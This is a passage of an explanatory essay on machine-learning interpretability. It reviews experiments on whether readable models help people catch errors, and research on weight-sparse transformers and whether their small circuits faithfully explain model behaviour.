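The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model performed roughly as well as the network. The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, which anyone could see in its asthma graph. Deleting the graph would only partly solve the problem. In the example above, the model would then no longer account for asthma, even though asthma patients are at higher risk without intensive care, so someone with medical knowledge has to redraw the graph.

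A team with only the neural network could also have found the pattern, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and watching the predicted risk fall. But they would have had to think to test asthma, whereas the readable model displays every variable, including those nobody suspects. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive treatment. Readability doesn't guarantee that people will notice such mistakes. Researchers on the original project also had readable models, but they had not recognised either of these two problems.

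### Whether people notice the mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, they asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the formula and half saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

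The two-variable formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It worked for ordinary apartments but overestimated the price of one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. The researchers used such apartments to test whether people would correct an obvious overestimate.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the overestimate |
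|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual flats | People corrected it less, but only without the warning |

People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-variable model, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by simply accepting the predictions.

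Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the unusual flat because the formula gave them so much to look at. The warning's success supports this explanation. In the third experiment, people had studied each flat before they saw the model, which may be why the formula did no harm there.

The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars, and they saw one kind of model in one setting, so doctors or judges might behave differently. The flat with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price. But the first two experiments included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the formula estimated its price less accurately than people who didn't.

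These results can be reconciled with the pneumonia case. The researchers found the formula's weakness by reading it, and they designed the unusual flats to exploit it. The pneumonia team likewise discussed a rule about all asthma patients at a meeting. In both cases, people who examined a readable model before anyone used it could predict where it would fail. The participants, however, had to judge one prediction after another, which is closer to how a busy doctor would use a model. A hospital might therefore gain more by having experts inspect the model in advance than by showing its formula with every prediction.

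Larger models are also harder to read. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly readable models would predict. People made more mistakes when a model required more operations. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the few terms that matter most for one patient, but hardly anyone would check them all.

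Extra information about an opaque model can do harm. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that people trusted a discriminatory model more when they received more information about it, although none of the information concerned its inner workings or possible bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. Rudin could fairly reply that both results concern information added to a model that people can't read. The apartment experiments are harder for her to dismiss, because they used a model that was as readable as a model can be.

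### Language models with most connections removed

OpenAI has tried to make language models themselves more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of their weights, the parameters that connect one part of a network to another, set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and zeroed the rest. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for a person to follow.

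The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

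One circuit let the researchers predict an error. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit measured the share of opening brackets among the tokens so far, and the model wrote two closing brackets if that share was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to forty tokens, the share falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write only one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This contradicts premise 5 of the argument for simplicity, at least for a small model and a simple task, because people worked out beforehand where a neural network would fail.

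Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes it easier to follow but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the leading ones. The results so far suggest that readable models do not remain competitive at scale, although *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work among signs that they can.

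Gao and colleagues hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

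### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that did an absurd task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A method that can find a circuit for a task the model never learned may also find false explanations of tasks it did learn.

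In another test, the model had to continue sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit could get these right by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's sex, but this method would always fail if both people were women or both were men. Many searches found circuits that failed in this way, although the complete model was right on 81% of sentences with two women or two men. Someone who trusted those circuits would have predicted errors the model didn't make.

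Drori blames the search method, not necessarily the sparse training. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the full model, a test that these circuits failed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They removed the weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They accepted a rule only if it also worked on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Part of the difference arises because a single weight in an ordinary model seldom has much effect. Even in the sparse model, most of the remaining weights had no reliable short description.

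Removing weights after training does not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) deleted up to 90% of the weights in a trained image network. The network's circuits then had fewer connections but tended to involve more parts, and with 90% of the weights deleted, it lost almost all its accuracy. Gao and colleagues removed connections gradually during training, while their models could still adjust, which may have led the models to simpler ways of doing their tasks.
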